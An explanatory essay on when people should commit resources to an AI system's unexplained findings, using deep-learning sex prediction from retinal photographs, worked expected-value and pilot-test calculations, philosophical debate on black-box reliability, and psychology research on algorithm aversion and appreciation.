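# Acting on an AI's unexplained findings: when people commit resources, and how trust is earned

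## What it means to act on a machine's finding

Machine-learning systems find patterns in data that people had not noticed, and some of those patterns lead to advice, such as which molecule a chemist should make or which patients a hospital should scan first. Often nobody, including the system's builders, can explain why the advice should be right, but somebody still has to decide whether to commit money, laboratory time or effort to it. That person can err by acting on bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer science have studied both errors as problems of trust and reliance.

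Photographs of the retina provide a well-documented case. A photograph of the back of the eye shows the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), the fovea (the small pit that gives the sharpest vision) and branching blood vessels. Doctors could not tell from such a picture whether the patient was a man or a woman. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, on data from 284,335 patients to find out which risk factors for heart disease the eye might show. They tested the networks on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 people. The networks' age estimates were off by about three and a quarter years on average. For sex, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

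An AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97 means that if one man's photograph and one woman's are picked at random, the network has a 97% chance of giving the man's the higher score for "male". Guessing would give 50%. Later papers often report the figure as "97% accuracy", but accuracy is a different measure, the share of photographs that the network labels correctly. *The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a new set of networks trained on German volunteers, and an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 went with an accuracy of 82 to 84%. If the scores for men and for women follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to roughly 91% accuracy, which is still remarkable for a task on which specialists were guessing.

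Eight years on, researchers know only part of what the networks respond to. Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that mattered most. For predictions of sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of samples and the blood vessels in 71%. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* that a heat map shows where a network is sensitive, but not whether it is responding to colour, width or shape. They therefore used the maps to generate guesses. In the published version, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), they listed 14 possible differences between male and female retinas and tested them on new images. Nine were significant, and five of those passed a second test on another new set. Men had a longer vessel network with more branches and junctions, more vessel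 coverage in one quadrant, and a darker area around the optic disc.

These differences are small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations in the earlier version of the paper, so a randomly chosen man would exceed a randomly chosen woman on any one measure only about 55 to 58% of the time. People can still learn to use them. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts scored 50% before the researchers taught them the cues and about 66% afterwards.

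This may not explain the 2018 result, because Poplin's stronger network may well depend on other cues. The Vancouver network learned from 3,306 images and reached an AUC of 0.73, while Poplin's learned from about 1.78 million, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, report that an ordinary regression on 42 measured features, such as the shape of the disc and the angles of the vessels, identifies sex correctly in 80.4% of people over 40. They call the basis of the AI's prediction elusive partly because they compare that figure with "97% accuracy", which overstates the gap. Some of the cues also conflict. Roa and colleagues measured slightly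 denser vessels in women, whereas the Vancouver group saw richer vessel networks in men, although the two groups measured different things.

A recommendation may lack a reason, a precedent or a quick check. The retinal finding came without a reason, since the 2018 networks produced only a score, and a recommendation that comes with nothing more is a black-box recommendation. It also had almost no precedent, meaning an earlier finding of the same kind that experts could compare it with. But it could be checked quickly, because every patient's sex was already on file. Anybody with labelled photographs could test a network against the answers, and groups in several countries did. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, for instance, reports an AUC of 0.94 for Malay, Chinese and Indian patients.

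Advice that costs money to follow is seldom so easy to check. The same 2018 work predicted major cardiac events, with an AUC of 0.70, but a doctor can check one of those predictions only by waiting to see whether the patient falls ill. A chemist can check a proposed compound only by making it. A hurricane forecast, by contrast, can be checked within days, however opaque the model behind it. The hard case is a recommendation that comes with no explanation, can't be checked beforehand and won't be tested soon, because the person must commit resources before any evidence about that particular recommendation comes in.

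### Patterns in data and models of causes

The missing reason has to do with how such systems are built. A doctor's model of anaemia is causal. Too little iron leads to too little haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, which makes the vessels on the surface of the eye paler. The doctor can use that model to work out what should happen if the patient takes iron. The developers of a learned model instead collect thousands of photographs with blood results attached, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the results as closely as possible. The procedure can use any feature that improves the match, and it doesn't distinguish features that the illness produces from those that merely tend to occur alongside it.

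*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network trained for one task can respond to both a sign of illness and a sign of who wears cosmetics. The researchers built an image generator that alters one attribute of a medical photograph at a time, and recorded how a trained network's prediction changed. Fainter vessels on the white of the eye raised the prediction of low haemoglobin, as doctors would expect, but so did thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the network's prediction that the patient was female, so the researchers suspect that make-up was standing in for sex and age. A doctor who saw only the network's score could not have told whether the vessels or the eyeliner had raised it.

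Their other examples are probably more typical. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected the prediction that it was abnormal, perhaps because hospital staff often use portable equipment to image the sickest patients in bed. In another example, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea lowered the predicted likelihood of badly controlled blood sugar. The ring becomes more common with age, so it should have raised the prediction. The researchers' best guess is that the screening programme that supplied the photographs had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, leaving older people who were unusually healthy. If so, the pattern was real in the data but resulted from the programme's referral rules.

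Whether a finding justifies an action depends largely on what must be true for the action to work. Testing certain patients first requires only that the pattern holds among those patients, so even a cue such as eyeliner might help in the clinic that supplied the photographs. Changing a feature to improve the outcome works only if the feature is a cause, and removing eyeliner would not change a patient's haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues state that their method does not establish causes and that prediction models differ from causal ones.

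Even the weaker claim can fail when the setting changes. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians report that their network correctly labelled 86.5% of photographs like those it had learned from, but 78.6% of photographs from a specialist eye hospital. Among the hospital's patients with disease at the fovea, the figure was 69.4%. The clinicians did not know what the network was responding to, so they could discover this weakness only by testing.

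Still, a causal model is not always the safer guide, because it contains only the causes people already know about. No causal model of the eye would have led anyone to look for a patient's sex in a retinal photograph.

### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

Lee and See, two human-factors researchers, published a widely used definition of trust in 2004 as the attitude that an adviser, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. Each can occur without the other. A geologist may distrust a prospecting model and still drill where it recommends because the company requires it, and an investor may trust a stock-picking system for years without buying any of the shares it picks.

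*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice and distinguishes three kinds of reliance. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
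| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose two laboratory managers, Ana and Ben, each receive the same 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Each follows 70 of the 100.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 90 |
| Ben | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58 |
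| Somebody who follows everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The two managers agree with the machine equally often, but Ana makes 90 good decisions and Ben makes 58. Ben follows 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, so his choices bear no relation to its quality. He would make 12 more good decisions if he followed all of it. Eight of the 22 experiments in the review nonetheless reported the rate of agreement, which, as Raees and Papangelis point out, ignores whether the advice was right. The field has also studied over-reliance, which 13 of the experiments measured, more than under-reliance, which eight measured.

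The table is limited for novel findings because no one can tell which column a decision belongs in until afterwards. A drug company that backs ten unlikely compounds, knowing that one success would pay for all of them, will probably follow wrong advice nine times and may still have decided sensibly each time. Appropriate reliance is therefore better used to score many decisions together than to judge any single one.

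A second difficulty is that people sometimes agree with a machine because they already thought the same. To separate influence from coincidence, many experimenters now ask participants for their own answer first, then show the advice and let them revise. They count how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer reject incorrect advice. The method works when people have some basis for their first answer. An ophthalmologist asked in 2017 to sort retinas by sex could only have guessed, and could not have caught the network's mistakes by studying the images more closely. With a finding like this, people need something other than expertise in the question to tell good advice from bad.

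### Why a commitment is stronger evidence than a rating

Experimenters often ask people how much they trust a system, usually on a questionnaire scale. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on the system appropriately. People rate the system as a whole but decide case by case whether to rely on it. They may also give high marks to a system that keeps agreeing with them, or low marks to one they have to use anyway. Lee and See's definition of trust includes possible harm, but people risk no harm by answering a questionnaire.

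Spending money or time on a machine's finding raises the stakes. A manager can praise a machine's candidate without giving anything up, but giving it half the year's testing budget means forgoing whatever else that money would have bought. Stakes seem to change behaviour even in experiments. Raees and Papangelis cite work in which people over-relied less when a correct answer mattered more to them, as it does when they are writing to their boss rather than guessing the mood of a tweet.

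A commitment shows that someone relied on the advice, but not the attitude behind the decision or whether the advice was worth relying on. People fund projects because a superior told them to, because the budget will soon expire, or because somebody else will bear the loss.

Most of the experiments involve decisions that commit few resources. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, often crowd workers recruited online, and in seven the AI was simulated. About half of the papers acknowledge that using laypeople, or tasks outside the participants' expertise, limits the results. Such studies can show that people follow wrong advice and reject right advice under controlled conditions. The rates they report are at best a rough guide to how often a research director with a real budget and months to think would do either.

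## When it is reasonable to act on advice nobody can explain

A research director can put the decision into numbers even when nobody can say why the machine chose what it chose. Suppose a project costs C, pays B if it succeeds and pays nothing if it fails, and let p be the probability of success. On average the project brings in p × B and costs C, so it is worth starting when

p > C/B.

A project that costs 10 and pays 50 if it succeeds is worth funding only if its probability of success is above 10/50, or 20%. An explanation matters to this decision only if it changes somebody's estimate of the probability, the cost or the payoff.

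### Where the probability comes from

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate projects are good. The base rate, meaning the share of good candidates before anyone hears any advice, is 5%. An AI system picks 200 of the projects, and 30 of them are good, so its picks succeed 15% of the time, three times the base rate. The advice is informative, but acting on it immediately still loses money, because each pick costs 10 and brings in 7.5 on average. That is an average loss of 2.5 per pick, compared with 7.5 for candidates drawn at random.

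The 15% depends on the pool as well as on the AI. The system has a hit rate h of 60% (it picks 30 of the 50 good candidates) and a false-alarm rate f of about 18% (170 of the 950 bad ones). With a base rate b, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that a pick is good:

p = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

If 10% of the candidates were good, 27% of the same system's picks would succeed, and the director could fund them all at a profit. If 1% were good, about 3% of the picks would succeed. The director therefore can't decide whether to spend anything knowing only that the system finds 60% of the good candidates. This makes findings without precedent difficult to act on, because there may be no earlier cases from which to estimate a base rate.

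### Paying a little to find out

Suppose the director can run a pilot test, a small trial before the full commitment, for 0.5 per candidate. The test passes 80% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, so among the AI's 200 picks, 24 good and 17 bad candidates would pass. A pick that passes has a 24/41 chance of being good, about 59%, which is well above the 20% threshold. A pick that fails has only about a 4% chance of being good, so the director drops it.

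Across all 200 picks, the pilots cost 100, the 41 funded projects cost 410, and the 24 successes pay 1,200. The net gain is 690, or 3.45 per pick. The director lost 2.5 per pick when following the same advice without running pilots first.

In decision theory, the value of information is the gain from learning something before making a choice. Without a pilot, the director's best choice is to fund nothing and earn nothing. With a free pilot, the picks would be worth 3.95 each, so the director should pay at most 3.95 for a pilot. A perfect test would be worth 6. The pilot has this value only because its result can change the decision, so a director who would fund the project regardless of the result would waste the 0.5 spent on the pilot.

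The pilot, too, accounts for only part of the profit. Running it on randomly drawn candidates would yield a profit of only 0.15 each. Where the profit falls between 0.15 and 3.45 depends only on the share of the AI's picks that are good.

| Share of picks that are good | Average result of funding every pick | Average result of piloting first and funding only those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −7.50 | 0.15 |
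| 10% | −5.00 | 1.80 |
| 15% | −2.50 | 3.45 |
| 30% | 5.00 | 8.40 |
| 50% | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 60% | 20.00 | 18.30 |

At 5% the advice is useless, because the picks are no better than a random draw. Below about 4.5% even the pilot doesn't pay for itself. Above 50% the director should skip the pilot, since it costs money and rejects a fifth of the good candidates. Doctors face the same three-way choice. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one.

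This assumes that the pilot catches bad candidates as well among the AI's picks as it does elsewhere, which may be false. If the AI favours molecules that a certain kind of simulation overrates, and the pilot is another simulation of that kind, many of the bad picks will pass. If half of them passed instead of a tenth, the plan would be worth only 0.05 per pick, which is almost nothing. Drug developers, who stage their spending in much this way, have reason to want a pilot whose errors have different causes from the AI's.

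### Losses beyond the stake, and budgets that run out

The simple rule assumes that a failed project loses only the stake. Suppose failure also causes irreversible damage L, such as polluting a site or injuring volunteers. The threshold then becomes (C + L)/(B + L). With L at 50, it rises from 20% to 60%, so a candidate that has passed the pilot, at 59%, falls just short. Passing a second pilot of the same quality would raise the probability to about 92%, above the threshold, if the second pilot's errors were independent of the first's.

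If the director could instead sell the equipment from a failed project for 5, the threshold would fall to 11%, even though the AI is as good as in the other cases. Its picks would then be worth funding without a pilot, though running one would still earn more.

Averages are also a reliable guide only if the director can keep funding projects after a loss. A company that can afford only one project still has a 41% chance of losing everything, even if it picks one that has passed its pilot. Such a company may reasonably decline a bet that a larger one should take.

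When the budget is limited, the director also has to compare the AI's picks with other uses of the money. Suppose the laboratory has plenty of conventional projects that also cost 10 and pay 50 if they succeed, which they do half the time. Each makes an average profit of 15. A pick that has passed its pilot has a better chance of success, 59%, but the laboratory has to pay for about five pilots to find one. With the pilots included, the AI's picks make a profit of about 1.35 per unit spent, compared with 1.5 for the conventional projects. The director should therefore turn down the AI's picks even though they are profitable, and doing so would not be a worrying kind of under-reliance.

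### Can reliability replace a reason?

Everything above depends on the 15% figure, which somebody must have estimated from the results of earlier picks. How well a track record supports such a figure is a large, separate subject. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the figure is enough to act on when no reason is given.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine it is often reasonable to act on advice nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to steady mood, they are still unsure why it does. Acting on plausible explanations, meanwhile, has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, but a series of clinical trials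 eventually showed that the theory was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support this position with a theory they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The signs they give of such a process are checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and the judgement of experts. They also argue against relying on explanations alone. A program that explains a black box is itself a program, so the user still needs a reason to believe its output.

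They do not claim that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first. Under the threshold rule, they can agree about p and still disagree about C and B, and a more accurate algorithm would not resolve that disagreement.

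The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points out that a drug's effect in a randomised trial carries over to new settings better than a model's test score does. A change of cameras or patients can make a model less accurate, as may have happened when one of the retinal networks was used on photographs from a specialist eye hospital. Grote cites a study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, add that a more accurate diagnosis may leave patients no better off if doctors misread it or ignore it. In that case, preferring accurate black boxes to interpretable models could lead to deaths.

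London had already asked for trials that measure patients' outcomes, and wanted hospitals to use each system only for tasks it had been tested on. These measures answer much of the objection, but they don't help much when a hospital buys a new scanner.

Even a committed reliabilist wants more than a high test score before trusting a system. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.95 on about 1,850 identity photographs. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not just memorised the pictures. Durán holds that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal because of their facial traits, however well the network sorts photographs. The base rate is another reason for doubt. About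 39% of the people in the photographs had convictions or were wanted by the police. Assume, for illustration, that the network flags 90% of such people and 10% of everyone else. Then about 85% of its flags would be right in that collection, but only about 8% would be right in a population where such people make up 1%.

Durán's test again relies on background knowledge, which is a problem when a finding is new. What doctors knew in 2018 would have counted against a network that predicted a patient's sex from the retina, much as background knowledge counts against one that predicts criminality from a face. The retinal finding survived because other groups could easily check it.

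### The case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can usually be both accurate and understandable. She prefers interpretable models, which people can follow directly, to black boxes explained by a second program. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest equally well. COMPAS's many inputs also make mistakes likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

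Rudin also found that understanding how a model works can help people make it more accurate. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from seeing what a model was doing, finding faults in the data and correcting them. She also suggests that if a black box can exploit a hidden pattern, an interpretable model might find it too.

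The word "might" is important there, because Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. With images, somebody has to think of a feature before a simple model can use it. The regression on measured features of the retina probably fell some way short of the 2018 networks, though the patients were different. Grote, who is sympathetic to Rudin, doubts that very simple models are feasible for such tasks and prefers neural networks with some readable parts.

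Her proposed rule is milder than her title. It would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it would not affect a finding that no interpretable model can match. Her weaker proposal would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A research director could use that figure. If 15% of the black box's picks are good and 13% of the interpretable model's are, the difference is worth 0.66 per pick in the pilot plan, and the director can consider whether being able to inspect the model is worth more than that.

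In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that a network's opacity doesn't matter when its output only directs scientists' attention to a promising hypothesis, which they then test by other means. The pilot plan fits this description. But *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that discovery and justification are often intertwined, because scientists have to judge which outputs are reliable enough to guide further work. The worked example supports this second view, since tests cost money and an AI whose picks are good less than 4.5% of the time is not worth even a pilot. Opacity matters less when a cheap, independent test exists, but the AI's reliability still matters.

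### Depending on somebody who knows more

People acted on reasons they could not follow long before neural networks. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes in relativity even though he cannot read the mathematics behind it. He thinks this is rational because a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. He concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, since a layperson who insists on working everything out alone will mostly end up with cruder beliefs.

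Hardwig's argument does not easily extend to a black box, because it requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who has read the studies. With the retinal networks, the chain ended with a score, and not even the engineers had a reason for thinking that a particular photograph showed a man.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that a layperson can choose between advisers using evidence about the source of the advice. He lists five kinds: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record. An AI that can't explain its findings offers no arguments. Agreement counts only to the extent that the advisers are independent. A hundred followers who repeat a guru's view add no evidence for it, and ten networks trained on the same photographs are in a similar position.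 Bias is easier for an outsider to investigate, and it can be large. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of reports funded by drug companies. A buyer might bear that in mind when reading a developer's own tests.

Goldman thinks an adviser's track record may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge today may become easy for anybody to judge later. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on that day will be able to see whether it does. An adviser who is repeatedly right must have some way of knowing, even if the layperson can't tell what it is. The weak point is applying that record to a new question. Somebody has to judge whether the new question is of the same kind as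 the old ones, and a layperson may be badly placed to do that. Goldman also concedes that a juror usually has no chance to look up an expert witness's record.

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that people should defer to a proven AI system by default but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the domain where the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable adviser disagrees, or the user knows something that the system plausibly did not take into account. Some philosophers would have the director set their own opinion aside entirely when the system's record is good, arguing that mixing a worse judgement into a better one makes it worse. Lange rejects this for AI systems, partly because they give none of the signs, such as hesitation or incoherent reasoning, by which people notice that a human expert is beyond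 their competence.

The last of these is the hardest to apply. Suppose a candidate has passed its pilot and has a 59% probability of being good, and the director then learns of a supply problem that is twice as common among bad projects as among good ones. If neither the AI nor the pilot took the problem into account, the odds halve and the probability falls to 41%, which is still enough to go ahead. If the AI's data already included supply problems, halving the odds would count the same evidence twice. Rudin raises this difficulty about COMPAS, which doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Many judges may not know this. They could check if the model were readable, but a director using a black box has to ask its developers what went into it, and they may not have kept a list.

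## How people weigh machine advice, and how novelty and errors change it

The research director in the worked example knew that 15% of the AI's picks were good. Most people who receive machine advice have no such figure, so they rely on their existing opinion of machines and any mistakes they have seen. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better, and algorithm appreciation when people give the same advice more weight because they think it comes from an algorithm. One person can show both by trusting a machine more than a stranger and their own judgement more than either.

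### Attitudes before any experience

Many researchers have asked people to compare an AI with a human before seeing either at work, and the answers conflict. To make sense of them, Qin and colleagues pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a person and the decision didn't seem to call for personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

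Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If the answers follow bell curves, a d of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of the human is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 64% of the time, which is a clear but far from unanimous preference. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for therapy and job interviews. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, attributes the resistance to people wanting to be seen as unique and doubting that a machine can see them that way.

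Proposing a compound doesn't call for personal treatment, so on this account a chemist's attitude to an AI's proposal should depend mostly on whether the AI seems better than chemists at the task. The chemist has little basis for judging that when the proposal is unprecedented. Doubts about capability matter a lot in impersonal tasks. In one of the robustness checks in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, aversion was strongest (d = −0.70) where personal treatment seemed unnecessary and AI seemed less capable.

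A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle and colleagues, 2025), found milder resistance, with an average d of −0.21 across 440 results from 76,142 participants. Its analysis output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a likely range for a new result of −1.20 to 0.78, from strong aversion to strong appreciation. People preferred human experts to AI (−0.27) but had no preference between AI and non-experts (0.01). Even when the AI performed better than the human, people did not clearly prefer it.

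Resistance was also weaker in studies from 2020 onwards (−0.12) than in those from 2015 to 2019 (−0.42). In the later period, people judged AI about as competent as humans (0.02), but their behaviour still tended to favour the human (−0.19). Qin and colleagues likewise found that appreciation was weaker in people's behaviour than in their stated attitudes.

The two reviews disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, though from only 13 results. The age of the studies is a more serious problem. The newest articles in Qin's review date from 2022 and those in Zehnle's from 2023, so most participants gave their opinions before chatbots became an everyday tool. Also, only 52 of Zehnle's 440 results came from experiments that gave participants a real incentive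 to answer as they would act.

### How far people move towards the advice

To put a number on how far advice moves people, experimenters compare the answers they give before and after it and calculate

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A person who guesses 140, receives advice of 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

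Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure in *Algorithm appreciation* with 202 people who were guessing a person's weight from a photograph. Everybody received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. People gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought an algorithm had produced it and 0.30 when they thought people had. The same thing happened with forecasts of pop-chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and predictions of whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The experimenters asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

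These participants still gave the algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some that their advice came from one random person and others that it came from an algorithm drawing on the estimates of 314 people. With one other person's guess, it is usually best to split the difference, a weight of 0.5, but participants gave it 0.24. The average of 314 guesses should get a weight of about 1, since one more guess adds almost nothing to it, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the best weight for it.

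### After people see the errors

Logg's participants never found out how accurate their adviser had been. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people choose between their own forecasts and a model's after seeing how accurate the forecasts were. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used facts from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. One group first made 15 forecasts and saw the results, another watched the model make 15, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Each participant then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

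People made larger errors than the model in both tasks, by 15 to 29% in the student task and by 90 to 97% in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both the model and the human perform, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to bet on it.

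The largest of the five experiments, in which 1,036 people did the airline task, gives a sense of the effect's size. The percentages below come from *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the team's own data that matched the original paper's results. The expectations come from the original paper.

| What people saw before choosing | Share who bet on the model | States they expected the model to rank perfectly, out of 50 | States they expected to rank perfectly themselves |
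|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 30 | 17 |
| Their own forecasts | 60% | 25 | 8 |
| The model's forecasts | 44% | 15 | 9 |
| Both | 42% | 16 | 9 |

The model ranked about 6 states perfectly and people ranked about 2. People had expected far too much of the model at first, so some of the confidence they lost after watching it was a sensible correction. Yet 58% of those who had seen both perform bet on themselves, even though the group still expected the model to get nearly twice as many states right as they would. The model's forecasts would have earned an average of 49 cents, while their own earned 30.

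The apparent conflict with Logg's result arises mostly because the two teams measured different things. Logg's participants weighed advice they had no reason to doubt, while Dietvorst's made an all-or-nothing choice, some of them after watching the model fail. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform did not shun it either, as the first row of the table shows. Logg and colleagues then repeated the airline task without feedback and varied the human alternative. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm; when it was their own, 66% did. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly the same in both groups, so the difference came from how people regarded their own judgment.

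Self-regard can't fully explain the aversion, though. In the last of the 2015 experiments, people chose between the model and a stranger, and seeing the model's errors still put them off it. One reason may be that people believe machines repeat their mistakes. Dietvorst's participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, and Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoid algorithms that err, partly because they assume algorithms can't learn. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion. The assumption is often wrong, but a model that nobody retrains will go on making the same mistake.

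More recent work on generative AI confirms that errors reduce use, but gives some reason to doubt that people overreact to them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

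If the tool had kept succeeding at the rates people had just seen, each use would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the version. The worst version was worth 20 cents less than the best, but people bid only 6 cents less for it, so they weren't very sensitive to how good the tool was. They were also too cautious about a good tool, undervaluing the best version by 18 cents and the worst by 4. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, since participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and had seen only ten diagrams. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person the same failures.

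Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to do more damage than failures on hard ones. Earlier studies had found that people think a model is less accurate when it fails at something easy. In this study, people's general expectations of AI did fall further after easy failures, but their bids were not significantly lower, which was another mismatch between ratings and payments.

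How much an error should matter depends on how often a good adviser errs. An AI whose picks succeed 15% of the time, as in the research director's example, has a 44% chance of producing five failures in a row. Random picks, which succeed 5% of the time, have a 77% chance. If the director initially thought the AI was equally likely to be useful or worthless, she should still think it has about a 36% chance of being useful after five straight failures. Those failures alone are too weak a reason to abandon it.

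### Giving people some control

People may dislike being bound to a machine that might be wrong, so letting them change its answers might make them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested this with 288 people who predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test and could use a model's forecasts. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. 32% chose to use the forecasts when they had to leave them unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

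People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average. The groups with some control over the forecasts also made more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses, mainly because more of their members used the model. In a later experiment, how much people could adjust the forecasts did not affect how many accepted the model. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts kept their confidence in the model after it erred.

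Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals, and 280 new participants. People were again more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. The adjustments sometimes helped. Sixty-eight participants did better than the model, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions.

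A decision to fund a project is harder to adjust than a forecast, because a pilot plant has to be built whole or not at all. The closer parallel to adjusting a forecast is being free to reject some of an AI's picks. A director who must accept all the picks or none may well choose none, but if allowed to reject some, may agree to work with the rest.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average effect size of 0.23. The most effective ways, at 0.55, changed the setting in which people encountered the algorithm. The researchers recommend further testing of two such changes, telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

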